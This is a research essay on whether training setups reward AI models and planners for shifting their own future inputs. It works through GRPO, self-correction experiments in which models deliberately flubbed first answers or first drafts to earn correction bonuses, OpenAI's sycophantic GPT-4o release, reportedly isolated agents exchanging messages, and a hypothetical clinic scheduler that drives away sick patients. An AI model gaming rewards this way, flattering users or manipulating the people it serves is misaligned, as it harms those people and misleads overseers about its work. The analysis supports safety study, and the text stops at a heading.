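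Simulations and live experiments have complementary weaknesses, as *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) both note in reviewing earlier work. Live experiments observe real behaviour, but platform policies restrict them and they usually cover only a short period. Simulations can run for as long as researchers like, but their results depend heavily on modelling choices.

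A short observation period could miss the effect, because the benefit of changing users may take months to appear. A live test would also have to separate the causes of change. Researchers could randomly assign users to two recommenders with the same myopic inner loop, only one of which had an outer loop that selected on long-run results. A third group, given random recommendations, would show how much people change for other reasons. If the recommender with the outer loop caused more change than the other one at the same accuracy and after the same time, that would be good evidence of a learned incentive. But the test would deliberately expose people to a system that might learn to manipulate them, and Kasirzadeh and Evans instead recommend more realistic simulations as the next step.

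## Do current ways of training language models carry this incentive?

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually trains a language model by rating and reinforcing one response at a time, which gives the model no direct reward for making its later inputs easier. The incentive appears when training credits an early output with reward that arrives later, and in two experiments on self-correction, models exploited such credit. Choosing between whole models based on user feedback could also reveal the incentive, though there is no direct evidence that it has.

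A training setup can carry this incentive only if a model's output in one episode can affect its input in a later one and some update or selection step rewards the model for that effect. If only the first condition holds, the model may still change its inputs, but by accident.

| Training setup | Can outputs reach later inputs? | Does training reward the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses to fixed prompts | No | No |
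| Several turns scored together | Yes, through the conversation | Yes |
| Prompts that the model wrote | Yes, through the new prompts | Perhaps, if selection continues over many rounds |
| Several episodes scored together | Yes, through the transcript | Yes, by design |
| Evolutionary search over agents | Yes, if agents leave something behind | Yes, if the benefit arrives in time and stays with their descendants |
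| Choosing releases by user feedback | Yes, through the users | Perhaps, if the tests last long enough |

### One response at a time

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The company gives the model a prompt, rates the model's responses, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. If the prompts come from a fixed list, nothing the model writes can affect the next prompt. In a longer conversation, the model may have written the earlier turns, but if the rating covers only the last response, the update gives those turns no credit.

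A popular algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

A_*i* = R_*i* − mean(R₁, …, R_*G*)

Here R_*i* is the reward for response *i*, and *G* is the number of responses in the group. A_*i* is called the advantage, and a positive advantage makes response *i* more likely. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If an easier prompt adds the same amount to every reward, the advantages don't change.

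In the prisoner's dilemma against one's own previous move, for example, suppose two of four sampled responses defect and two cooperate. If the previous move was to cooperate, defecting earns 1/2 and cooperating earns 0, so the group average is 1/4. If the previous move was to defect, defecting earns −1/2 and cooperating earns −1, so the average is −3/4. Defecting has an advantage of 1/4 in both cases. The previous move's effect therefore cancels within each group, whereas with plain REINFORCE it cancels only on average over many updates.

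One view in the debate about myopic training is that policy gradients train a reward-seeking model to defect against its later self, and that only selection between whole policies would change this. The claim about defection fits the algebra and the experiments with small learners, but selection isn't the only way to produce cooperation. Some Q-learners cooperated without it, and a policy-gradient method will also favour cooperation if its designers credit each move with enough of the reward that follows.

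In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. An episode here spans more than one token if, as Carlsmith understands it, training a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, also rewards computation at one position that helps predict later tokens. Since the text is fixed, this doesn't let the model change its inputs, but a curriculum that picked later documents based on the model's results on earlier ones would. A model could then get easier documents by doing badly at first, although the gradient on each document would still push it to do well on that document.

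### Several turns scored together

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might make messes so that it could clean them up. Language models can face a similar incentive when they learn to correct their own answers.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a model answer each question twice. To stop it from settling on one answer and repeating it, the method gives the second attempt a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts and α is ideally above 1. The sum of all the rewards is then

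r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

With α = 2, two correct answers are worth 2 in total, but a wrong answer followed by a correct one is worth 3. If training credited the first attempt with the whole sum, it would reward the model for getting the first answer wrong.

*PAG* (2025) found a related failure. Its model answers a maths problem, judges whether the answer is correct, and tries again if it judges the answer wrong. A correct answer and an accurate judgement each earn a reward of 1. When the judgement was also credited with reward from the second attempt, the model ended up calling every answer wrong, including the correct ones.

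A simple calculation shows why this increases the model's reward. Suppose a first answer and a second attempt each have an 80 per cent chance of being correct. Calling the first answer correct earns 0.8 on average and ends the exchange. Calling it wrong earns only 0.2 on average but allows a second attempt, which earns another 0.8, for a total of 1. The model therefore gets more reward by making the worse judgement. The researchers prevented this by crediting each turn only with its own reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0 between turns. *MONA* (2025) also uses myopic optimization to prevent reward hacking over several steps.

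The clearest case of mistakes that look deliberate comes from *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart. The model writes a draft, sees the resulting image or error message, and writes a second draft. The paper compares several rewards. The three below all include the second draft's score.

| Added to the second draft's score | First drafts that ran | Second drafts that ran | Charts that improved |
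|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.8% | 95.2% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 if the second draft scores higher | 64.5% | 96.0% | 87.5% |
| The same bonus, plus half the first draft's score | 96.5% | 97.5% | 2.2% |

With the bonus alone, the model's first drafts became much worse, and its second drafts were about as good as without the bonus. *MM-ReCoder* describes the poor first drafts as intentional. The figures don't establish intent, but they show that training favoured bad first drafts once correcting them earned a reward.

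Counting half of the first draft's score removed most of this behaviour but not the incentive. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a small flaw that lowers the first draft's score by 0.01 reduces the reward by only 0.005, while fixing it adds 0.1. Even so, the model repeated its first draft unchanged in more than half of cases. *MM-ReCoder* attributes such repetition to the base model's weakness at self-correction, since changing code that already works tends to make the chart worse. A model better at small corrections might learn to leave small flaws in its first draft so that it can fix them later.

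In both experiments, training credited earlier turns with later reward, so the incentivized episode covered the whole exchange, even if the designers thought of each turn as a separate task.

### Prompts that the model wrote

The forum post *AI Mistake Seeding* suggests that models might learn to plant mistakes even when training rates only their latest response. The post acknowledges that this hypothesis is untested. It assumes that the judge, whether human or AI, sometimes prefers a response that corrects an earlier mistake to one that was right from the start. The post compares this to the experience of the author's cousin, whose school graded drafts, proofreading and corrections separately. He lost marks because his first draft contained too few errors, so he added typos on purpose in later essays.

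Training would directly reward the model for correcting mistakes, but not for planting them. The post therefore discusses outer loops that might reward planting them. In its most detailed proposal, a model writes some of its own training prompts. In each round, a judge discards bad responses (rejection sampling), the model trains on the rest, and the updated model writes prompts for the next round.

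The post's example is a model with four tendencies, each producing a quarter of its responses. A is helpful, B makes small mistakes and corrects any it sees, and C and D are harmful. The judge discards a quarter of B's responses and three quarters of C's and D's, but keeps most of A's. If it keeps 90 per cent of A's, B's share of the training data rises from 25 to 35 per cent, although A's rises further, to 42 per cent. B also adds mistakes to the new prompts, which it can then correct in the next round.

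The post suggests that B could eventually dominate, but this requires a strong preference for corrections. Suppose 35 per cent of the new prompts contain a mistake. On the other 65 per cent, the judge still keeps B's responses 15 percentage points less often than A's. For B to gain on A in the second round, the judge must keep B's responses at least 28 points more often on the prompts with mistakes:

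0.35 × 28 ≈ 0.65 × 15

A judge that slightly prefers corrections would therefore not be enough. B would also do worse if A learned to correct mistakes without making any, which seems likely because the judge rewards corrections directly.

The proposed mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that it explains the behavior of current models. The hypothesis began with its author's impression that recent Anthropic models were subtly misaligned, which is not evidence of any particular cause. The results from *PAG* and *MM-ReCoder* make it more plausible that models can learn to produce errors for later benefit, but in those experiments the updates credited the errors directly. A better test would be to train two copies of a model over many rounds with the same judge, one on prompts it wrote itself and the other on prompts from an unrelated model. If only the first copy made simple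 mistakes increasingly often, that would support the hypothesis.

### Several episodes with the transcript kept

Some training deliberately rewards a model for benefits in later episodes. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let a model attempt the same task three times. The environment resets after each attempt, but the model keeps the full transcript, so it can learn from its failures without changes to its parameters. The model's reward is the number of successful attempts.

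They train with GRPO, which here compares complete sequences of three attempts. Suppose the model produces these four:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | 2 | 1 |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | 1 | 0 |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | 1 | 0 |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | 0 | −1 |

Every action in a sequence receives the same advantage, so training reinforces the failed first attempt in the top row and leaves the successful first attempt in the second row unchanged. Reinforcing the failed attempt is useful if it gathered information that made the later successes possible. The researchers describe the three attempts as separate episodes, but the incentivized episode covers all three.

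The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, then tested it on two tasks it had not seen in training. One was finding its way through a maze, and the other was Mastermind, in which it had to work out a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. They compared it with the original model and with one trained on the same games to succeed in single episodes.

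| Success on the third attempt | Original model | Single-episode training | Cross-episode training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The Mastermind result is good evidence that the longer objective changed what the model learned, since single-episode training made performance worse there. There is less evidence that the model gave up early success to do better on later attempts. After failing once in the maze, the model trained on the longer objective visited an average of 4.7 new positions on its second attempt, only slightly more than the 4.1 for the model with single-episode training. Lin and colleagues also trained models of three sizes. The larger models did much better on the third attempt but only slightly better on the first, where the largest sometimes did worse. The researchers think that larger models may use the first attempt to gather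 information, but they didn't test this by offering the models a choice between certain success now and information for later.

Because the environment resets, the model can't make the maze easier. It can only improve the information in its transcript, which is what the researchers want. If it could leave files behind or influence a user who returned for the next episode, the same objective would reward any change to the files or the user that led to more successes. Designers could reduce this incentive by giving later episodes less weight. Lin and colleagues mention concurrent work by Yan and others with an objective that can be seen as a discounted version of their own.

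Rewarding long-run success doesn't guarantee far-sighted behaviour. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payouts and must balance trying new options against using the best one so far. The trained models often earned higher average rewards by exploiting what they already knew, but this made them somewhat less robust in the long term. In the terms used for auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), training may reveal an incentive that the model doesn't pursue.

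### Selection between agents

Evolutionary search creates variants of an agent, scores them, and builds the next generation from the best. It resembles population-based training (PBT), which produced cooperation in the dilemma. But in the dilemma, each learner has its own environment, so a learner that cooperates gets the benefit itself. If language-model agents share one environment, an agent that makes it easier also helps its rivals, so its descendants gain no advantage in selection unless they benefit more than the others do.

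As with PBT, selection favours making the environment easier only if the benefit arrives before the agent's lineage dies out.

Designers can remove the channel between generations by starting each agent in a fresh environment, but agents may find another channel. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages. This shows that isolation can fail, but it doesn't show that training rewarded the exchange.

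The mistake-seeding post assumes that cost keeps AI companies from using evolutionary methods to train language models. It does suggest that AI research works a little like evolution, since researchers try many training methods and keep the ones that produce better models. Carlsmith makes the same point and adds that models whose tendencies help them spread may become more common over time. But he expects both effects to be weak enough, compared with gradient descent, to ignore when estimating how likely models are to scheme.

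His view seems right for most research decisions. Choosing the best of eight checkpoints (saved versions of a model) gives at most three bits of information about which behaviour to keep, while gradient descent adjusts the model thousands of times using far more data. But weak selection could still matter if gradient descent didn't change the relevant behaviour. In the dilemma, the inner loop trained against cooperation, whereas many of a language model's habits may have little effect on the rating of any single response.

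### Choosing releases by user feedback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented example of a selection step that depended on user feedback. The company finished rolling it out to ChatGPT users on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

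OpenAI says that it used user feedback both to train the model and to decide whether to launch it. During training, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT served as an additional reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. Before the launch, it gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two versions perform with different users. OpenAI measures this performance by ratings, preferences between responses, and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

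A model's responses can affect its later inputs here, because they influence whether users come back, what users ask, and what ChatGPT's memory feature stores about them. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. The A/B test could also reward these effects, because a user's ratings and usage on the fifth day may depend on what the model said on the first.

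Still, the incident is weak evidence of a learned incentive for ADS. Users often like an agreeable response immediately, so rewarding their ratings is enough to explain the sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't report that the model did better in the test because it had changed its users. The incident does show that user feedback can lead a developer to select a model despite warnings about its behaviour. Because the developer selects the whole model, its other behaviours could be kept too.

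One of the proposed remedies could strengthen the incentive. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should penalize flattery that users come to regret. But a model might also raise long-term satisfaction by changing what its users want, as a recommender did to raise long-term engagement in simulations by Carroll and colleagues. In its later statement, OpenAI says it will block launches over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good, which is a safeguard against this problem.

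### Can the dilemma test work on a language model?

Krueger has proposed running the prisoner's-dilemma test on language models. He expects pretraining to produce a model that ignores the consequences of its predictions, but he sees some ways it might not. For example, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) speculates that a model might learn to follow functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were also choosing for every copy of itself. Such a model could predict the current example badly to make later examples more predictable, as in the supervised unit test. But whenever this raised the loss on the current example, gradient descent would work against it.

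There are two main obstacles to applying the test to a language model. First, Krueger and colleagues designed it to evaluate learning algorithms, and a finished language model is no longer learning. Second, the small learners learned the goal from their rewards, whereas someone has to tell a language model what to maximize. A prompt that says to maximize only the present reward mainly tests whether the model understands and follows instructions.

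The other obstacle is that language models learn from text by people who plan ahead, so a model may cooperate because it is imitating how a far-sighted person would continue the text. Critics consider this a central problem for such tests because nobody can reliably separate a model's own tendencies from those of a character it is simulating. Two partial solutions are to look for behaviour that stays the same across very different prompts, and to write the test in an invented language or another form unlike anything in the training data. Krueger would be most concerned about failures that imitation could not explain.

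No one appears to have published a run of the original test on a language model, but some recent work measures related behaviour. *Coopshift* (2026) gave models from seven lineages scripted records of earlier play in seven games, then asked for a single decision in round 41. One version of the prompt said the game would end after this round. The other said that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, that actions would be visible in future rounds, and that the goal was to maximize long-run points. The study used 22 histories and sampled 20 decisions for each prompt. The instructions about the future raised cooperation for some games and checkpoints and lowered it for others.

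This makes it risky to infer a model's time horizon from its cooperation in any one game. *Coopshift* also doesn't test the incentive from training, because it states the goal in the prompt and doesn't train the models on the consequences of their choices. Its prompts differ in several ways at once, so the results can't isolate the effect of expecting another round.

Questionnaires have similar limits. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a "myopic-reward" question set about choosing between smaller immediate rewards and larger delayed ones. Its instructions tell the model to answer as someone who prefers one or the other, so the answers show how well the model plays that role.

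A closer equivalent of the original test would convey the goal through training. Researchers could fine-tune copies of a language model on the dilemma, with two meaningless symbols as the moves and no description of the game. One group of copies would receive credit for each move separately, and another for the total reward over ten moves. The first group should learn to defect and the second to cooperate. A third group could receive credit for each move separately while researchers regularly copied the best performers. If only the second and third groups learned to cooperate, imitation would be an unlikely explanation, because all the copies started from the same model.

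## What does this mean for a planner graded on outcomes?

A planner's plans can change which situations it faces later, so it can have the same incentive to cause such changes as the learners in the experiments. Training works against this incentive when each update credits a plan only with its own results, but can favour it when developers choose between whole planners by their results over many months. No one appears to have tested this on a working planner, so the argument rests on the structure that planners share with the small learners and on how much their differences matter.

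### Execution and inheritance

A planner outputs plans which other people or systems carry out. Each period runs as follows:

1. The planner sees a situation, *s*_*t*.
2. It outputs a plan, *p*_*t*.
3. Others carry out the plan.
4. Someone scores the outcome.
5. The next situation depends on the present one and on what was done.

The planner's score is *R*_*t* = *f*(*s*_*t*, *p*_*t*), where *s*_*t* is the situation and *p*_*t* is the plan, and the next situation is *s*_*t*+1 = *g*(*s*_*t*, *p*_*t*). The planner has an incentive to shift its future inputs if some plan lowers *R*_*t* but leads to situations in which the planner can gain more than it lost.

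This holds even if the planner produces only text and has no access to software or machinery, as long as people carry out its plans often enough to change later situations (execution) and its later scores depend on those situations (inheritance). If every problem comes from a different client, for example, the planner's scores don't benefit from the changes its plans cause.

The online post *Open Problems with Myopia* explains the appeal of myopic systems with the example of a system that has to imitate a person. That system could make its next task easier with just a sentence of advice giving the person a simple plan, because a person carrying out a simple plan is easier to imitate.

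### Planning as a bounded service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed making planning one of many separate services. He argued that people could have very capable AI without building a single agent with long-term goals, because each system would perform tasks of limited scope and duration. His standard example is a translation system, which may know a lot about the world but has no goal beyond translating the text it is given. He thinks planning can work in much the same way. Some components would generate and test candidate designs, people would decide which to use, and no component would have the task of bringing about a particular future.

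He expects such systems to stay on task because anything else is inefficient. Long-term goals don't help with a bounded task, so developers who optimize for quality and cost will tend to remove any activity that serves such goals. This is a good argument as long as the measure of performance ends with the task. For translation it usually does, since one translation has little influence on which document comes next. But people carry out plans to change something, and the next planning problem often comes from that change. If developers judge a planner by a year of results, the effort it spends on making later problems easier is useful by that measure, and pressure for efficiency would preserve it.

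Carlsmith gives three reasons people readily assume that training responds to results over the same span as a natural-seeming unit of activity: reward arrives at the end of the unit, the environment resets afterwards, or actions have no obvious way of affecting later units. All three usually hold for translating unrelated documents, but only the first holds for a clinic that plans its appointments month by month.

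Drexler's proposal also contains a step that could act as an outer loop. His services stay fixed while in use, but developers upgrade them with experience pooled from many deployments. If the developers keep whichever version had the best results at its sites, they reward a planner for the situations it brought about. They can avoid this by, for example, using the experience only to correct forecasting errors.

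He also suggests applying fixed, memory-free copies of a system to many problems, so that each decision is a single move made without knowledge of earlier ones. He recommends this to stop AI systems from colluding, but it would not remove the incentive described here. The agent in the dilemma test had no memory either, and population-based training (PBT) still led it to cooperate, because the environment preserved the effect of its last move. A clinic's patient list can likewise preserve the effects of a planner's earlier decisions.

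Drexler allows for such problems. He warns that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He also lists as a research question how evolutionary pressures might produce strategic behaviour in systems that nobody designed as agents. A planner that developers select on long-run results is a simple case of this.

### A clinic scheduler

In this hypothetical example, a planner schedules a clinic's appointments one month at a time, and the staff carry out the schedule. The planner's score is the percentage of appointments that finish on time. Appointments with complex patients, those who have several illnesses, are the most likely to overrun.

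Plan H gives all patients the time they will probably need. If the clinic always uses it, the score is 80 each month. Plan S puts complex patients into short slots at inconvenient hours. Their appointments overrun even more, which costs 5 points this month. But it also discourages many of them from returning, which adds 10 points next month. The effect lasts only one month, because new complex patients keep arriving. The score is therefore

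R = 80 − [5 if the clinic uses S this month] + [10 if it used S last month]

| | H this month | S this month |
|---|---|---|
| **H last month** | 80 | 75 |
| **S last month** | 90 | 85 |

The rewards in this table are those of the dilemma test, multiplied by 10 and then increased by 85, with H as defection and S as cooperation.

In any month, H scores 5 more than S, whichever plan the clinic used the month before. An algorithm that credits each plan only with its own month's score therefore favours H. But a clinic that always uses S settles at a score of 85, while one that always uses H stays at 80. So developers who run each planner in its own clinic and compare the results will favour a planner that uses S, provided the comparison lasts long enough.

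| Length of trial | Average score, always H | Average score, always S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 75 |
| 2 months | 80 | 80 |
| 3 months | 80 | 81.7 |
| 6 months | 80 | 83.3 |
| 12 months | 80 | 84.2 |

The table assumes that both clinics used H before the trial. In general, suppose S costs *c* points every month and each month of S brings *b* points after a delay of *d* months, where *b* is greater than *c*. Over a trial of *n* months, S has the higher average if

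*n* > *bd*/(*b* − *c*)

With the numbers above, the trial would have to last more than two months. If patients took six months to leave, it would have to last more than a year.

The developers may favour S even without comparing planners. Suppose they keep a library of old schedules and rank each type by its average score. If clinics use each plan in half of all months, and repeat last month's plan with probability *r*, the averages are 75 + 10*r* for S and 90 − 10*r* for H. At *r* = 0.5, H leads 85 to 80. At *r* = 0.9, S leads 84 to 81, because most months of S follow another month of S. S leads whenever *r* is above 0.75, which is quite likely in practice because few clinics would redesign their schedule every month. Comparing only months that began with similar patient lists would show H ahead by 5 again.

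### The same numbers from preventive care

Under another plan, P, nurses spend part of each month checking complex patients' medication and treating problems early. This takes time away from booked appointments and lowers that month's score by 5 points. The next month, fewer patients arrive with complications, which raises that month's score by 10 points. P has the same scores as S in every month and after every history.

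An algorithm that learns only from the scores must therefore treat P and S alike. Updates based on each month's score work against both, so a training process that hides the incentive to drive patients away also hides the incentive to keep them healthy. The clinic then scores 5 points a month less than it would with P, and its patients go without the preventive care. If developers instead select planners on a year of results, they favour P and S equally, and the result depends on which one the planner is more likely to come up with. That may well be S, since annoying people is easier than curing them. Even if a planner finds P, it could still gain from S. If the two effects add up, a planner that does both scores 90, so selection would favour combining them.

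Some extra measurements would not help either. The clinic might count how many complex patients come back and penalize the planner if the number falls, but the number can also fall under P, because healthier patients need fewer appointments. The clinic would have to find out why each patient stayed away, for example by following up the missing patients and estimating how they would have fared under another plan. Krueger and colleagues mention work by Schulam and Saria on predicting how a patient would do under a different treatment. That work aims to make the predictions accurate, but someone at the clinic would still have to decide which changes in the patient list are welcome.

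The choice between hiding and revealing the incentive therefore depends on what else the clinic can do. If the managers can recognize the value of preventive care and tell the planner to include it, a planner that ignores later months loses little. If they rely on the planner to discover good investments, hiding the incentive loses much more. Hiding still seems the better default for this clinic, since driving away people who need treatment is much worse than missing a gain of 5 points. Revealing the incentive could be better in a setting where bad investments do little harm and good ones bring large gains.

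### How far do the experiments carry over?

The learners in the unit tests had one or two parameters, ran in environments that needed almost no compute, and could go through selection after every step. A real planner differs in several ways, most of which weaken the effect.

A planner sees its situation, whereas the agent in the dilemma saw nothing. This should prevent the kind of cooperation that Q-learning produced, because a scheduler that sees its patient list can compare S with H for similar lists. But the list must be informative enough, because a planner that sees names and ages without diagnoses will still mix up easy and difficult months. Seeing the list also does not protect against selection between whole planners, because a planner that always chooses S averages 85 either way.

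Real outcomes are also slow and noisy. Suppose that a clinic's monthly score varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 10. If the developers compare one clinic on S with one on H for a single month, after S has had time to take effect, the clinic on S scores higher only about 64 per cent of the time. To raise that to 95 per cent, they need about 22 months of data for each plan, which takes nearly two years with one clinic on each. Developers who upgrade the planner twice a year make 20 such choices in a decade, while PBT with an interval of one step makes 20 in 20 steps.

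Selection can also keep a behaviour only if some version already shows it. If one version in a hundred drives complex patients away, a developer who tries eight versions has about an 8 per cent chance of including one that does. Over 20 rounds with eight new versions each, the chance rises to about 80 per cent, but the version must then win its comparison and survive later training. In the unit tests, large populations removed the obstacle of including such a version.

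Whether later training removes the behaviour depends on how the planner learns between upgrades. If it keeps learning from each month's own score, those updates push it back towards H. If it stays fixed between upgrades, as Drexler recommends for services in general, live results don't push it back. Keeping a system fixed makes it easier to test, but then only selection responds to what happens in the clinic.

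#### People can refuse

The people who carry out the plans are a safeguard that the experiments had no equivalent of. A receptionist may notice that the sickest patients always get the worst slots and change the schedule. Suppose the staff accept S with probability *a* and otherwise use H. The planner's long-run average is then 80 + 5*a*, so refusals shrink the advantage of S without reversing it. They can reverse it if they are costly. If every refusal costs *k* points, perhaps because the staff lose time rewriting the schedule, S is better than H only if

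*a* > *k*/(5 + *k*)

With *k* = 5 the staff must accept S more than half the time, and with *k* = 15 more than three quarters of the time. Review therefore protects well against plans that look bad, but poorly against plans whose effects nobody notices. If S meant slightly shorter slots and slightly longer waits for some patients, the staff might accept it every month.

Drexler points out that a system which optimizes its advice to produce results also has an incentive to make people accept the advice, by manipulating them if necessary. He proposes optimizing advice for the results it would have if people accepted it. Those results don't depend on how likely people are to accept the advice, so the system gains nothing from being persuasive.

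This is a sound answer to the problem of persuasion, but it doesn't determine whether the planner chooses S. If the result means only this month's score, H is better by 5. If it also includes next month's score, S is better by 5, because it lowers this month's score by 5 and raises next month's by 10. Conditioning on acceptance doesn't change either figure.

Selecting planners by their realized results can also undo his solution. If the staff accept S half the time, a planner that always proposes it averages 82.5. A version that explains the same plan more persuasively and gets it accepted 90 per cent of the time averages 84.5. Developers who keep the version with better results will favour persuasive versions, even if they trained each one on results conditional on acceptance. Drexler sees a similar danger in competition between developers. If their success depends on demand for their systems'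 advice, the market will often favour advice that appeals to people over advice that helps them.

#### One planner at many sites

A planner that serves many clinics gets results much faster. Drexler expects developers to pool experience in this way, as makers of self-driving cars do, because *N* systems collect a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time. Comparing S and H takes 22 months of data, which 22 clinics on each plan would collect in one month, after the month in which S takes effect. Noise is therefore a much weaker protection with a widely used planner than with one at a single clinic.

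Pooling makes H's advantage clearer when the developers compare monthly results and S's advantage clearer when they compare long-run results.

Clinics may also affect each other. Suppose the patients S drives away go to a neighbouring clinic and lower its score by 10 points the next month. If one clinic uses S and its neighbour uses H, the first scores 85 and the second falls to 70. The developers see a 15-point advantage and move every clinic to S. Each clinic now drives away its own complex patients but receives its neighbour's, so they all score 75, down from 80 under H. Preventive care harms no neighbour, so in this version of the example the scores do distinguish it from S, but only in the total for all clinics. A company that compares versions clinic by clinic would miss the difference.

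#### A planner that can forecast

The small learners could find the strategy only by trying it. A capable planner might predict that long waits drive patients away and work out plan S before any clinic had used it. That would reduce the number of trials needed and remove most of the protection that slow outcomes provide.

A planner that predicts next month's patient list perfectly but maximizes only this month's score will choose H, because forecasting alone gives it no reason to choose S. Forecasting matters once something in training rewards later results. The planner can then learn that later results count and use its forecasts to apply that lesson to strategies it has never tried.

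The developers may not realize they have taught this lesson. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an article on what trained AI systems might come to pursue, an episode is best defined as the set of actions that share a reward, so one episode can span many transcripts. Under this definition, if developers train the scheduler on its clinic's annual result, its twelve monthly plans form one episode, even if each came from a separate run. In another article, Redwood Research considers rewards computed and given long after the actions. A hospital that trained the planner on a review of patients' health after two years would extend the period that counts toward reward to two years.

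Redwood Research also describes a hypothetical system that pursues influence over its developers' future deployments, even when this lowers its present reward. If a scheduler of this kind knew that the company would keep the version with the best year, it could choose S without any previous selection on annual results. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that training will produce such systems. This possibility requires a much stronger assumption than the rest of the argument, which assumes only that developers keep what scores well.

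A planner that counts only the present month might still choose S if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose, as an evidential reasoner would. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 from its successor in the next episode. An agent that doesn't press the button gives up 1 point but can expect that its predecessor didn't press it either, and so expect to avoid losing 10. A scheduler that chose S could likewise expect 85 instead of 80. A planner that sees its patient list has less reason to treat its choice as evidence, because it can already infer from the list what its predecessor did. No learner in the unit tests could reason this way, so those experiments provide no evidence on how likely a planner is to do so.

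### When the worry applies

Five conditions must hold before a planner is likely to learn to shift its own inputs:

1. **Execution.** People or systems carry out its plans closely enough to change later situations.
2. **Inheritance.** The planner, or another copy whose results count as its own, has to deal with those situations.
3. **Profit.** The later gain in score is larger than the immediate cost.
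4. **Credit.** Some update or selection step counts the later gain in the planner's favour.
5. **Discovery and survival.** The planner finds the strategy by chance or by forecasting, and neither noise, further training nor human refusals eliminate it.

With the first three, the incentive is present. The fourth reveals it, and the fifth determines whether the planner pursues it. Many ordinary uses of planners fail at least one condition:

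| Use | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| Staff rewrite most of the schedules | Execution |
| The planner writes one plan for each of many unrelated clients | Inheritance |
| Patients who leave make no difference to punctuality | Profit |
| Updates credit each plan only with its own month | Credit |
| The company compares versions for one month, but patients take six months to leave | Credit |
| A single clinic tries two versions for a year | Discovery and survival, in most cases |
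| A chain of clinics tries many versions and keeps those with the best year | None, if one of the versions uses the strategy |

The last use is the one to worry about, and it could arise from ordinary good business practice. A company might test versions at separate sites and keep the ones with the best annual figures. Its developers might never call this training, and might regard each monthly plan as a separate task. We can't tell from the constructed numbers how often a profitable strategy like S exists, or how often a planner would find it. That depends on the clinics and planners, and a company could investigate by checking whether its best-scoring sites also had the largest changes in the cases they received.

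## Which training setups avoid it?

A planner is least likely to learn to shift its own inputs if training credits each plan only with that plan's results and developers never choose between planners by their live results. But this also hides the incentive to make good long-term investments. Judging plans before anyone carries them out can restore some of those investments, but the result then depends on the judge. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues tested as a remedy, worked in their unit tests but needs many separate copies of the world.

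### How context swapping works

Context swapping is meant to stop an outer loop from rewarding learners for changes they make to their own inputs. Krueger and colleagues train N learners in N copies of an environment and rotate the learners through the copies in a fixed order. In each copy, a learner observes, acts, receives its reward and moves on. With five copies, a learner that starts in copy 1 might act in copies 2, 3, 4 and 5 before it returns to copy 1.

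The number of copies, N, should be larger than T, the number of steps between the outer loop's comparisons of the learners. Each learner then spends at most one step in any copy before the next comparison. With five copies and an interval of ten steps, every learner would visit each copy twice per interval and could benefit on the second visit from what it did on the first.

Rotating learners through copies of the environment passes the benefit of a changed environment to the next learner in that copy. Population-based training (PBT) ranks learners against each other, so a learner that improves the environment for its successor lowers its own rank.

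In the clinic example, plan S costs 5 points this month and adds 10 next month, so a planner that stays in its own clinic averages 85 with S and 80 with H. Now suppose a company rotates its planners among many clinics every month. If a share *q* of the planners use S, the average scores are

H: 80 + 10*q*

S: 75 + 10*q*

H scores 5 more than S whatever *q* is. When every planner uses S, they all score 85, but a single planner that switched to H would score 90 and come first. Selection therefore spreads H until every clinic scores 80.

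These are averages, and an individual planner's score depends on which planner it follows. If each planner always moves one clinic along, it always takes over from the same neighbour. A planner that uses S and follows another user of S scores 85, while a planner that uses H and follows another user of H scores 80. Changing the order of the rotation from time to time would even this out.

### Results in the unit tests

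Context swapping brought learners under PBT close to the level of learners without an outer loop in both unit tests. It also worked with REINFORCE as the outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues don't explain the exception, in which 10 agents with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It may be due to chance, because PBT copies only two learners at a time in a group of that size, and a cooperator can spread through the group by luck before the inner loop has trained it to defect.

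No Q-learning run with swapping ended in majority cooperation. After a swap, the previous move belongs to a different agent, which breaks the correlation that caused the original failure.

Swapping between only two Q-learners might be less reliable, since Banchio and Mantegazza's two separate players also learned to cooperate.

### Where swapping fails

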